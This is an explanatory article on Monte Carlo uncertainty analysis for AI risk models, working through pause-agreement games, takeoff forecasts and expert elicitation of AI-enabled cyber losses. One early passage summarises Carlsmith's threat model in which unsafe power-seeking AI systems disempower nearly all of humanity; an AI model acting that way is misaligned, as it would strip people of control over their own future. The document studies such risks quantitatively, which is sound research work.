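# Monte Carlo uncertainty analysis for simulation models of AI risk

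## Why one run of a model is not enough

Monte Carlo uncertainty analysis measures how much a simulation's result depends on inputs that nobody knows exactly. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value, then has a computer run the model thousands of times, each time with values drawn at random from those distributions. The output is the number of runs in which a given outcome occurred, such as a catastrophe or a treaty that holds.

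Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed the Monte Carlo method at Los Alamos in the late 1940s to track neutrons through fissile material. Quantified risk assessment began in the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) singles out the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion's textbook *Uncertainty* (1990) then gave policy analysts a general treatment of uncertain inputs.

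### What a simulation model of AI risk computes

A simulation model of AI risk takes inputs such as growth rates, delays and failure probabilities, runs them through equations or a series of stages, and produces an outcome, such as a catastrophe by some date, a pause that holds, or a sum of money lost. A parameter is an input whose exact value is unknown. A draw is a set of values, one for each parameter, and a trajectory is the course of events that follows from a draw. Models in the AI literature differ considerably in how much happens between the inputs and the outcome.

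The simplest models are chains of conditional steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. They include the claims that powerful systems able to plan will become feasible, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy, and that the unsafe ones will end up disempowering nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier claims hold, and the overall estimate came to about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Estimates of this kind are sensitive to small changes in the steps because the probabilities are multiplied together. In an invented example, six steps at 60 percent each give a product just under 5 percent, and six steps at 70 percent each give almost 12 percent.

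Models of AI research growth centre on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses such a model to find the conditions for a software-driven intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. Two ratios must both exceed one. The efficiency ratio is the growth of AI research output per unit of computing power, on tasks AI can already do, divided by the growth of research input. The capability ratio compares how fast the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks with the same input growth, after an adjustment for how much the remaining human tasks delay the rest.

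With best guesses for all six inputs, the efficiency ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and the capability ratio is 3.45, so the single run ends in an explosion. Only 49 percent of 200,000 draws do. This gap is less surprising given how close the efficiency ratio is to the threshold of 1. Efficiency growth about 7 percent lower would prevent the explosion, and the range that Tadepalli considers runs from less than half the best guess to more than double. The best guesses for two of the inputs are also high in their ranges, so the median capability ratio across the draws is 2.01, well below the single run's 3.45.

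Models of yearly losses are more like an insurer's calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The paper presents nine such models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by well-resourced states. Nine security experts estimated how much AI raises each quantity in one model, and language models prompted to act as experts made the estimates for the other eight. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure, whose last step is to run the model on random samples from the experts' distributions.

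Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the value they think most likely. The product of those values is neither the average total loss nor the most likely one, so it isn't a useful summary of the total. Murray and colleagues give this as their reason for not multiplying everyone's best guesses once, though that would be much less work.

The remaining kind of model covers races and agreements between rival developers or states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Its answers are so exact that it is a good example of how a single run can go wrong.

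### A pause agreement, run once

In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop research on stronger AI for 36 months, but either may cheat. The model calculates the last month in which both countries would still choose to keep the agreement, given what it costs them to monitor each other. With the baseline inputs, the result is month 18.9.

The date depends on how quickly a cheater can catch up compared with how quickly inspectors can detect the cheating. Suppose the leader stands still while the follower secretly carries on. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows, which at first supplies 81 percent of its progress. As the gap closes, there is less left to absorb, so a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. Compute (chips, data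 centres and the electricity to run them) keeps growing while both countries comply, doubling every six months in the baseline, so a secret programme that starts later has more hardware to close the same visible gap. Catch-up time falls to 8.61 months by month 12 of the pause and to 5.74 months by month 24.

A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring, which Gan measures in expected findings per month. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if the agreement collapses into a race. Relative to the race, undetected cheating gains 2.2 and compliance gains 1.5. Cheating is no better than complying once the monitoring rate multiplied by the catch-up time reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the rate, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, which caps the rate at 1.5/27,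 or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the catch-up time is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, and it drops below that at month 18.9.

Gan chose the monitoring cost of 27 for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can monitor at twice the rate, the catch-up time they need drops to 3.45 months, and cooperation lasts through month 31.8. (Only 4.2 months of the pause then remain, so the leader restarts on schedule before a secret advance could succeed. The game no longer applies, but the agreement has not broken down.) If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need 13.79 months and have only 12 on the first day, so cooperation never begins. Raising the cost by about 74 percent, to 47, is enough to prevent cooperation.

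The time the leader takes to restart after a finding matters as well. Combining it with the monitoring cost gives nine runs of the same model, with these last supportable months:

| Monitoring cost | No delay in restarting | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never | never | never |

Other inputs change the date about as much. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last supportable month is 10.9. If the leader would end up with 60 percent of strategic control after an open race, instead of the baseline's even split, the last supportable month is 2.9, because the follower then has less to gain from cooperating. The catastrophe risks in the payoffs can affect when cooperation becomes supportable as well as when it stops being supportable. The baseline puts these risks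 at 10 percent under cooperation and 40 percent in a race, whereas the paper's simulation of the scenario gives 2.3 percent and 80 percent. With the simulated risks, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so the follower has no reason to fear a response.

Gan acknowledges this: "The clock comes from the physics; the date comes from chosen inputs." The shrinking catch-up time seems to be the sturdier finding, since it follows whenever compute grows during a compliant pause. The month is less certain. The decimal in 18.9 reflects how precisely a computer can solve the equations, not how well anyone knows the cost of monitoring a rival's data centres.

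A table of alternative runs is better than a single run, but it doesn't show how much weight each result deserves. A reader can't tell, for example, whether a doubled cost is a remote possibility or about as likely as the baseline. Tables also grow quickly, since three values for each of six inputs make 729 combinations. Monte Carlo analysis varies every parameter at once and draws each value from a probability distribution, so plausible values come up more often than implausible ones.

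### Three sources of uncertainty

Doubt about the monitoring cost is parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the right values to put into a model. The efficiency growth in Tadepalli's model is a better-documented example, because researchers have tried to measure it and their estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The most relevant estimate tracks the decline in the compute that AI models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Because that estimate rests on a small set of models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from the training of AI models. In the resulting range, which better measurement would narrow, AI research becomes between about 1.5 and 7.5 times as efficient each year.

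Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model's equations, stages and causes are the right ones. Gan's model, for example, needs a rule for when the danger ends. Under one rule, the first country to reach the final capability milestone ends the danger from both, perhaps through a defensive intervention. Under the other, the slower country remains dangerous until it also reaches the milestone. With a 24-month mutual pause and identical parameters, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent under the first rule and 79 percent under the second. Drawing more samples under one rule would not produce the other's result.

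Inherent randomness is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if every parameter were known. In Gan's game, inspectors find a secret programme at random, at a steady average rate. At the lowest rate that deters cheating on the first day, about 0.032 findings a month, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the probability of one within the 12-month window is about 32 percent. Two identical violations under identical monitoring can end differently. This rate deters cheating by lowering the cheater's expected payoff, but a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of going undetected during the window.

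A probability of this last sort covers only part of the uncertainty. The 7 percent and the 79 percent each come from a single run, in which the model adds up the monthly danger along one trajectory. Each percentage accounts for chance, given the inputs, but not for error in the inputs themselves, though a reader may well assume it covers both.

### The response-window example

A smaller model makes the method easier to follow. In the response-window example, one country secretly breaks a pause agreement, and the other has to detect the violation and respond before the cheater catches up. Let C be the time the cheater needs to catch up, and D the time the other country needs to detect the violation and respond, both in months from the start of the violation. The agreement succeeds if D is shorter than C.

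Gan uses nearly the same condition, except that a scheduled end to the pause can also end the exposure. The example leaves that out, along with payoffs and monitoring costs, but what remains still constrains a treaty. In one of Gan's illustrations, a follower cheats at month 12 of a 24-month pause, and inspectors find out ten months later. That meets a one-year detection standard, which would have been good enough on the first day of the pause. But by month 12 the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so the inspectors find out too late.

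Both times in the example follow a log-normal distribution, which means their logarithms follow a normal (bell) curve. This distribution suits a delay that can't be negative and is about as likely to be twice the median as half of it.

| | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time C | 12 months | 6 to 24 months |
| Detection plus response time D | 8 months | 3.2 to 20 months |

There is a 5 percent chance that the value falls below the range and a 5 percent chance that it falls above it. These numbers are invented, except for the median of 12 months, which is Gan's catch-up time at the start of a pause. Gan's figure is based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on a measurement. In reality, the spread in D would reflect both ignorance about how good the inspectors are and luck in what they find, but the example treats all of it as parameter uncertainty.

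In a single run of the model at the medians, the agreement succeeds because detection and response take 8 months and catch-up takes 12. In a draw where detection and response take 15 months and catch-up takes 10, the agreement fails, even though both values lie well inside their ranges. The trajectories from many such draws form an ensemble, and the success rate is the share of draws that meet the stated condition. When C and D vary independently, this rate is 72 percent.

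That figure depends on the ranges as well as the medians. If the medians stay the same but the ranges widen to 3 to 48 months for C and about 1.3 to 50 for D, the success rate falls to 61 percent. The run at the medians still ends in success, with the same four months to spare.

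## Choosing distributions for the uncertain parameters

A model's distributions need as much justification as its equations, because the width of a parameter's range can change the success rate. An analyst defines each quantity so that someone could in principle measure it, gathers evidence, chooses a distribution shape, fits it to the evidence, and checks what the fitted distribution implies at the extremes.

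### Defining the quantity and gathering evidence

Two experts asked to estimate "detection plus response time" could easily time different things. One might start counting when the cheating government approves the secret programme, another when the first chips start running. They might also disagree about whether the response is complete when the other government decides to restart research or when its laboratories are back at full speed. Their estimates could then differ by several months only because they used different definitions. A useful test of a definition is whether someone who knew every fact about the events could state the value without asking what the question means.

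*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, carefully defines the quantity it estimates, which is how long AI will take to get from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The report weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if there are enough copies to replace the people doing it, if the change would be profitable, and if organisations that made it a priority could adapt their work within a year. Davidson still expects the percentage to be hard to measure, but using it is much better than asking when AI will reach "human level".

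Evidence can come from measurements, historical frequencies, similar events or expert judgment, and it often conflicts. One of Davidson's parameters is the ratio of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks to the amount needed for 20 percent of them. Comparing successive language models suggests a ratio of about 100,000. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ, which Davidson admits is heroic, suggests about 100. Davidson settles on 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. Davidson did not derive this range from a formula, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different one. But it shows the extent of the disagreement, which a single estimate of 10,000 would not.

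### Fitting a log-normal distribution

The response-window example uses a log-normal distribution for its two delays. This distribution often suits costs and numbers of attackers too. The analyst can calculate its two parameters, the mean and standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm, from a 90 percent range.

A normal distribution has 90 percent of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. The logarithms of the low end L and the high end H are therefore 2 × 1.645, or 3.29, standard deviations apart, with the mean halfway between them:

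log-mean = (ln L + ln H) / 2

log-standard deviation = (ln H − ln L) / 3.29

For the two times in the response-window example, this gives:

| | 90 percent range | ln L | ln H | Log-mean | Log-standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time C | 6 to 24 months | 1.79 | 3.18 | 2.48 | 0.42 |
| Detection plus response time D | 3.2 to 20 months | 1.16 | 3.00 | 2.08 | 0.56 |

Converting the log-means back gives medians of 12 and 8 months, which match the medians stated in the example. This check matters because a log-normal distribution has only two parameters, but an expert who gives a median and a range has given three numbers. If the expert had given the same range for D but a median of 12 months, no log-normal distribution would have fitted all three.

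The divisor is 1.35 for a 50 percent range, 2.56 for an 80 percent range, 3.29 for a 90 percent range and 3.92 for a 95 percent range. Statistical papers usually report 95 percent intervals, and using 3.29 on one makes the distribution about a fifth too wide.

A published trend in AI capabilities is a good practice example. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days. For a simulation that runs in years, the growth rate is ln 2 × 365 divided by the doubling time in days. This gives 1.93 log points a year, where one log point means multiplication by 2.72, so task length grows about 6.9-fold each year.

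Converting doubling times to growth rates swaps the ends of the interval, because a longer doubling time means slower growth. The 161-day doubling time gives 1.57 log points a year and the 107-day doubling time gives 2.36. Dividing the difference by 3.92 gives a standard deviation of 0.20 for a normal distribution. A log-normal distribution fits slightly better, since 131 days is almost exactly the geometric mean of 107 and 161. Its log-standard deviation is ln(2.36/1.57)/3.92, or 0.10. For an interval this narrow, the two distributions give nearly the same draws.

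METR's interval describes how precisely the data determine a past trend. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether the trend will continue, or about whether longer tasks on a test suite mean proportionally more useful work. An analyst who uses 1.57 to 2.36 as the range for growth over the next five years assumes that both uncertainties are negligible. A wider range would usually reflect the analyst's actual uncertainty better.

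The log-normal's main weakness is its upper tail, which has no limit and grows quickly as the range widens. If an expert puts the damage from an attack between $1 million and $1 billion, the fitted distribution has one draw in a thousand above about $21 billion, a figure the expert never considered, and those draws can dominate the average. The problem is smaller for C, where the fit has one draw in 2,000 above 48 months and one in 2,000 below 3 months.

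### Other shapes and when they mislead

Checking the extremes of the fitted log-normal distribution for D shows that detection and response take longer than three years in only about one draw in 290. Inspectors might never find a well-hidden programme, and a log-normal distribution of any width gives that outcome a probability of zero.

The remedy is a mixture distribution that places some probability at infinity. The analyst estimates how likely inspectors are to ever find the violation, and how long detection and response will take if they do. If the chance of never finding it is 10 percent and the original range applies to the other cases, the success rate drops from 72 to 65 percent. Better inspectors can't raise the rate above 90 percent unless they also find some of the programmes that would otherwise stay hidden. The same kind of mixture suits the arrival date of a technology that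 may prove impossible. If the original range already allowed for "never", adding probability at infinity counts the same doubt twice. The mixture's mean is infinite, but its median is finite as long as the probability at infinity is below 50 percent.

Probabilities and shares have to stay between 0 and 1, so the beta distribution is the usual choice for them. Its two parameters, a and b, set the mean at a/(a + b), and for a given mean, larger values make the distribution narrower. If an attack step succeeded in 3 of 20 comparable cases, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the result is a beta distribution with a = 4, b = 18 and a mean of 18 percent. When a parameter is below 1, the distribution can put a lot of weight very close to 0 or 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, for example, the mean is 10 percent, but 7 percent of the draws are below one in a thousand. If an expert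 is unsure whether a probability is one in a hundred or one in a million, it's better to choose a distribution for its logarithm and cap the probability at 1.

A uniform distribution makes every value between two bounds equally likely. It suits a quantity with real physical or legal limits and no reason to favour any part of the range. Analysts also use it to express ignorance, but it isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the quantity is expressed. If a doubling time lies between 60 and 240 days, a uniform distribution for the doubling time has a median of 150 days. A uniform distribution for the corresponding growth rate covers the same range but has a median equivalent to 96 days, which implies much faster growth.

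If even the order of magnitude of a parameter is uncertain, a log-uniform distribution is usually better than a uniform one. Between 1 and 100, a log-uniform distribution puts half the draws below 10, while a uniform distribution puts only about 9 percent there. However, the log-uniform is sensitive to its bounds, which people often choose casually. Reducing the lower bound from 1 to 0.01, perhaps to be safe, moves the median from 10 to 1.

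The triangular distribution needs a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, which experts find easy to supply. It works for a quick first model of a bounded quantity, such as the length of a construction project. But it understates the uncertainty when the experts' "minimum" and "maximum" are only low and high guesses. For example, if they estimate a catch-up time of 6 to 24 months, with 12 most likely, the triangle's 90 percent range is only 8.3 to 20.7 months, and a catch-up time of 25 months is impossible. The related PERT distribution puts more weight on the most likely value. With minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b, its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, compared with (a + m + b)/3 for the triangle.

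### Asking experts for ranges

Some parameters have no usable data, so the analyst has to ask experts. The analyst usually asks for each expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the parameter. Many interviewers ask for the 5th and 95th first, because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it.

People usually give ranges that are too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa (1982) asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges that should have missed the true answer 2 percent of the time. The ranges missed about 40 percent of the time. Specialists may do better in their own field, particularly if they get quick feedback as weather forecasters do, but AI risk offers very little such feedback.

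Overconfidence on this scale makes a large difference to a simulation. Suppose the expert in the response-window example gives 90 percent ranges that contain the truth only half the time. The correct divisor is then 1.35 instead of 3.29, and the real 90 percent range for D is about 0.9 to 75 months instead of 3.2 to 20. Correcting C in the same way lowers the success rate from 72 to 59 percent.

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), measures this error before the analyst relies on any expert's answers. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile for calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. Over 20 questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above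 the 95th. The expert's score is the probability, from a statistical test, that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from these counts at least as much as this one did. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001.

Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving enormous ranges, and sets the weight to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. In practice the weights depend mostly on calibration, because informativeness varies far less between experts. Good calibration questions are hard to find for AI risk. An expert might be well calibrated about last year's benchmark scores or ransomware payments and still be badly wrong about AI systems that don't exist yet.

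Structured discussion helps with another problem: experts may lack each other's information or misread the question. In a Delphi study, they give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version with an open discussion between two private rounds. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then state their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. This lets them choose a range they can defend without having to work out a 5th percentile. The analyst has to use the stated confidence when fitting the distribution, because a range of 6 to 24 months gives a log-standard deviation of 0.42 at 90 percent confidence and 0.54 at 80 percent.

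### Cyber risk from AI misuse: a worked case

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol in their December 2025 study, one of the most detailed elicitation exercises on AI risk. Their nine risk models cover phishing, data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial of service, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of small infrastructure sites, sabotage of large infrastructure sites, and state espionage. They used each model to estimate expected yearly losses in dollars at three levels of AI capability.

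At the baseline level, attackers get no significant help from AI. The researchers took the baseline estimates from police and government figures, security companies and news reports, and an outside expert reviewed each model. The middle level represents the best AI available when they ran the study in October 2025. Leading systems then completed 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5 percent in BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking skill. At the highest level, which the researchers call saturated, an AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

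The experts estimated how each AI capability level would affect each quantity in the model. For example, they had to judge how many groups would attempt ransomware attacks on small firms if an AI could complete a particular benchmark task, and how likely those groups would be to gain initial access. With ten quantities and five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then do a second round after a workshop led by experienced forecasters. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. To limit the work, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

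Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken too long, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, with five prompts describing security experts with different backgrounds. The prompts had Claude work through the steps needed to solve the benchmark task before giving an estimate and a range. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran this process on the small-firm ransomware model, which allowed a direct comparison.

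The language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the risk model multiplies the quantities together, and in some places the humans' estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times larger than the language model's. The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were prompts to the same model. Some of their estimates fell when the AI being assessed could do a harder task, although the prompt said it could do all the easier ones too.

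The researchers fitted beta distributions to the experts' probability estimates and PERT distributions to their estimates of quantities. They treated the experts' bounds as percentiles and used a fitting procedure to find the outer bounds. This avoided the usual mistake with triangular distributions, which is to treat experts' bounds as absolute limits. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the step probabilities, each conditional on the step before. It uses the product as the attack's success probability when it calculates the yearly loss.

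Seven of the nine models had a higher expected loss at the middle level than at the baseline, with phishing increasing most. Losses were higher again at the saturated level. The two decreases at the middle level were for espionage and ransomware against large firms. The rationale in the language model's output was that AI tools of the time might slow down skilled attackers. But its estimates also replaced the baseline's wide, skewed ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which can lower the expected loss even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, a PERT distribution from 0 to 100 with its peak at 10 has a mean of 23.3, while one from 5 to 20 with the same peak has a mean of 10.8. So at least part of the estimated decrease seems to come from the shapes of the distributions rather than from a predicted effect of AI on attackers.

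The spread of yearly risk widened with AI capability in almost every model, so the distribution for saturated AI is much flatter than the one for the baseline. The human estimates for ransomware were especially skewed, with more than three quarters of the draws below the mean loss. Their tail also became heavier at each higher capability level. The language model's estimates showed no such pattern and had their narrowest spread at the middle level. The human pattern seems more sensible, since nobody has observed attacks by people with saturated AI.

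All of this spread reflects parameter uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. The researchers acknowledge that rare, enormous losses probably need a separate tail model, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Comparisons between the models may be more useful, though for eight of the nine models they depend on a language model's judgment.

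### Pooling experts or running each separately

Murray and colleagues gave their experts equal weight, but they checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as someone aware of being an outlier probably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This test is weaker than Cooke's because it compares experts with each other, and the whole group could be wrong.

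When they combined the estimates, the researchers picked one expert at random for each draw and took every parameter from that person. This keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 1 percent success rate, and another expects 1,000 with a 10 percent success rate. They predict 1 and 100 successful attacks. If the simulation picks an expert separately for each parameter, half the draws give 10, which neither expert believes. (Dependence between parameters has other causes too, and experts are only one of them.)

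Averaging the experts' percentiles is another common approach, but it hides more of their disagreement. Suppose two experts accept the distribution for C in the response-window example but disagree about D. One puts it at 2 to 8 months, the other at 10 to 40. Running the model separately with each expert's distribution gives success rates of 97 and 20 percent. Drawing from each expert half the time gives 58 percent. Averaging the logs of their percentiles before running the model gives 69 percent. The averaged distribution is no wider than either expert's on a log scale, and it is centred on 8.9 months, a value both experts consider unlikely.

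The mixture's 58 percent is the better single number if both experts are equally credible. But a treaty negotiator would probably learn more from the separate results, 97 and 20 percent, because the next step is to find out why the experts disagree. If they disagree because one knows about an inspection technology and the other doesn't, discussion should bring them closer. If they have different theories of how a government would hide a programme, it makes sense to run each theory separately and show the mixture alongside. With dozens of experts who differ only slightly, the mixture is enough.

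### Borrowing a distribution from similar events

Where experts have little evidence, the analyst can start with data on something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls a distribution built this way a lookalike distribution and describes two ways to build one. The paper's example is a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots and has no record yet of how they fail.

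An analyst can keep the distribution of delays from older, non-AI robots for ordinary days and add a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure. The combined distribution is (1 − ε) times the old one plus ε times a heavy-tailed one, such as the generalised Pareto distribution that insurers use for very large losses. This suits a system that works much like its predecessor most of the time but may fail in new ways. The analyst must choose ε and the heaviness of the tail by judgment, and these choices largely determine the estimated risk of a disaster.

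The other way is to start with the old system's distribution and refit it as records from the AI system come in. Perrier recommends testing regularly whether the borrowed shape still fits, and switching to a heavier-tailed one if it doesn't. This works well for typical delays, because those data arrive quickly, but it's much slower for extremes. If one job in a hundred ends in a serious failure, it takes about 300 jobs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and many more to estimate how bad such failures get. A warehouse can collect records of 300 jobs in a day, but there will never be 300 violations of an AI treaty to learn from.

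The natural source for D is the time that inspectors took to uncover past violations of arms-control agreements. But the record contains only violations that someone eventually found, so a distribution fitted to it would be too optimistic unless the analyst also assigned some probability to a violation never being found. The cyber data have the same problem, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. An analyst who borrows a distribution should therefore say which differences between the source and the modeled case matter, and in which direction each would move the range.

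### The Full Takeoff Model under two distributions

An earlier project shows how much a single distribution can matter. The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's 2023 report, tracks spending on AI, improvements in chips and algorithms, and how research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. The research organisation Epoch AI programmed the model and ran 10,000 draws.

For most parameters, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws came from a log-uniform distribution between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half from one between the best guess and the aggressive value. This method is simple and keeps the median at the best guess even when the range is lopsided. But no draw can fall outside the conservative and aggressive values, and the density can jump at the best guess for no real reason.

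Some combinations of sampled parameter values implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, which Davidson considered false in 2023. The simulation discarded these combinations and redrew every parameter except the training requirement, whose distribution already accounted for the limits of existing AI. This check at the extremes, applied to the whole model, lowered the median ratio between the compute needed for full automation and for 20 percent automation from 10,000 to about 2,000.

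The training requirement is the compute needed to train, with 2020 algorithms, an AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Its distribution came from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting framework based partly on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Davidson raised the requirement tenfold because full automation is more demanding than the capability Bio Anchors considered. Davidson also lowered the probability that training would need more compute than evolution used, from 10 to 4 percent. The resulting median was about 10^36 operations, while the report puts the largest training run by the time it was written at about 3 × 10^24.

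Some researchers thought this far too high, so Davidson repeated the analysis with an "aggressive" distribution that had a median of about 10^31. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the rest of the analysis was unchanged. The takeoff times below are the years from 20 percent to full automation of cognitive tasks in the general economy, in draws where full automation arrives before 2100.

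| Percentile | Full automation, standard | Full automation, aggressive | Takeoff, standard | Takeoff, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

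Changing this one distribution brought the median date forward by almost ten years. The chance of full automation by about 2044 rose from roughly one half to four fifths. The later percentiles moved most. Under the standard distribution, at least a tenth of the draws hadn't reached full automation by 2100, while under the aggressive one the 90th percentile was 2054.9. Takeoff also became faster, partly because a lower total requirement leaves less room for a large gap between 20 percent and full automation. It also leaves more room to speed up by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run.

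Running the two distributions separately was probably right, since they represented different views about what it takes to build such an AI. Combining them with equal weight would give a median of about 2038, judging by the published percentiles, but would obscure that the disagreement was over the training requirement.

Davidson adjusted the model's takeoff times by eye to reach a final forecast, because the model left out sudden jumps in capability, which would make takeoff faster, and delays in putting AI to use, which would make it slower. The adjustment kept the median at 3 years but widened the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

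## Drawing the samples and counting the outcomes

Once every parameter has a distribution, the simulation itself takes six steps:

1. Define the outcome as a yes-or-no condition, including any threshold and end date.
2. Draw one value for each parameter from its distribution.
3. Run the model with those values.
4. Record 1 if the trajectory meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N results.
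6. Add up the results and divide by N to get the success rate.

"Catastrophe" is too vague for step 1, because a program can't check whether it has happened. "More than a million deaths from an AI-enabled attack before 2050" would work. The end date can matter as much as the threshold. In the standard run of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI reaches full automation by 2043 in about half the draws and by 2070 in about four fifths.

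The division in step 6 has to include every draw. Leaving out draws on which the model crashes can bias the success rate, because crashes tend to come from extreme parameter values. Analysts sometimes leave draws out on purpose, which is legitimate if the report says so. Davidson's takeoff times, for example, cover only the draws in which full automation arrives before 2100, which probably excludes some of the slowest takeoffs.

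For step 2, the computer usually generates a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the parameter value with that fraction of the distribution below it. In the response-window example, random numbers of 0.90 for C and 0.35 for D give a catch-up time of 20.6 months and a combined detection and response time of 6.5 months, so the agreement succeeds. Random numbers of 0.33 for C and 0.87 for D give 10 and 15 months, so it fails.

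OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide for measurement laboratories, describes a similar procedure. The analyst keeps the model's full output from every draw and sorts the values, and can then read off percentiles as well as count successes. The parameter values are worth saving too, since they will be needed for any later study of which parameters matter.

The response-window example has an exact answer to check the program against. The agreement succeeds if ln C is greater than ln D. Both logarithms follow normal distributions, so their difference does too. Its mean is 2.485 − 2.079, or 0.405, and its standard deviation is the square root of 0.421² + 0.557², or 0.698. The mean is therefore 0.405/0.698, or 0.58, standard deviations above zero, which gives the agreement a 72 percent chance of success. Few models of AI risk can be solved this way, but a simplified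 version often can, and running the program on that version is a good way to find programming errors.

### Sampling error and the number of draws

An ensemble of 1,000 draws won't give exactly 72 percent. To see how far off it is likely to be, let p be the success rate that an unlimited number of draws would give. Each draw contributes 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of one result is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of N results has a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². The sampling error, expressed as a standard deviation, is the square root of what remains:

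sampling error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With p at 72 percent, the sampling error is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 draws and 0.45 points for 10,000. About 95 percent of ensembles give an estimate within two sampling errors of p, so 1,000 draws will usually give between 69 and 75 percent, and 10,000 between 71 and 73. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and one more reliable decimal place takes a hundred times as many. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so Monte Carlo analysis is practical with dozens of them, which is too many for a table of every combination.

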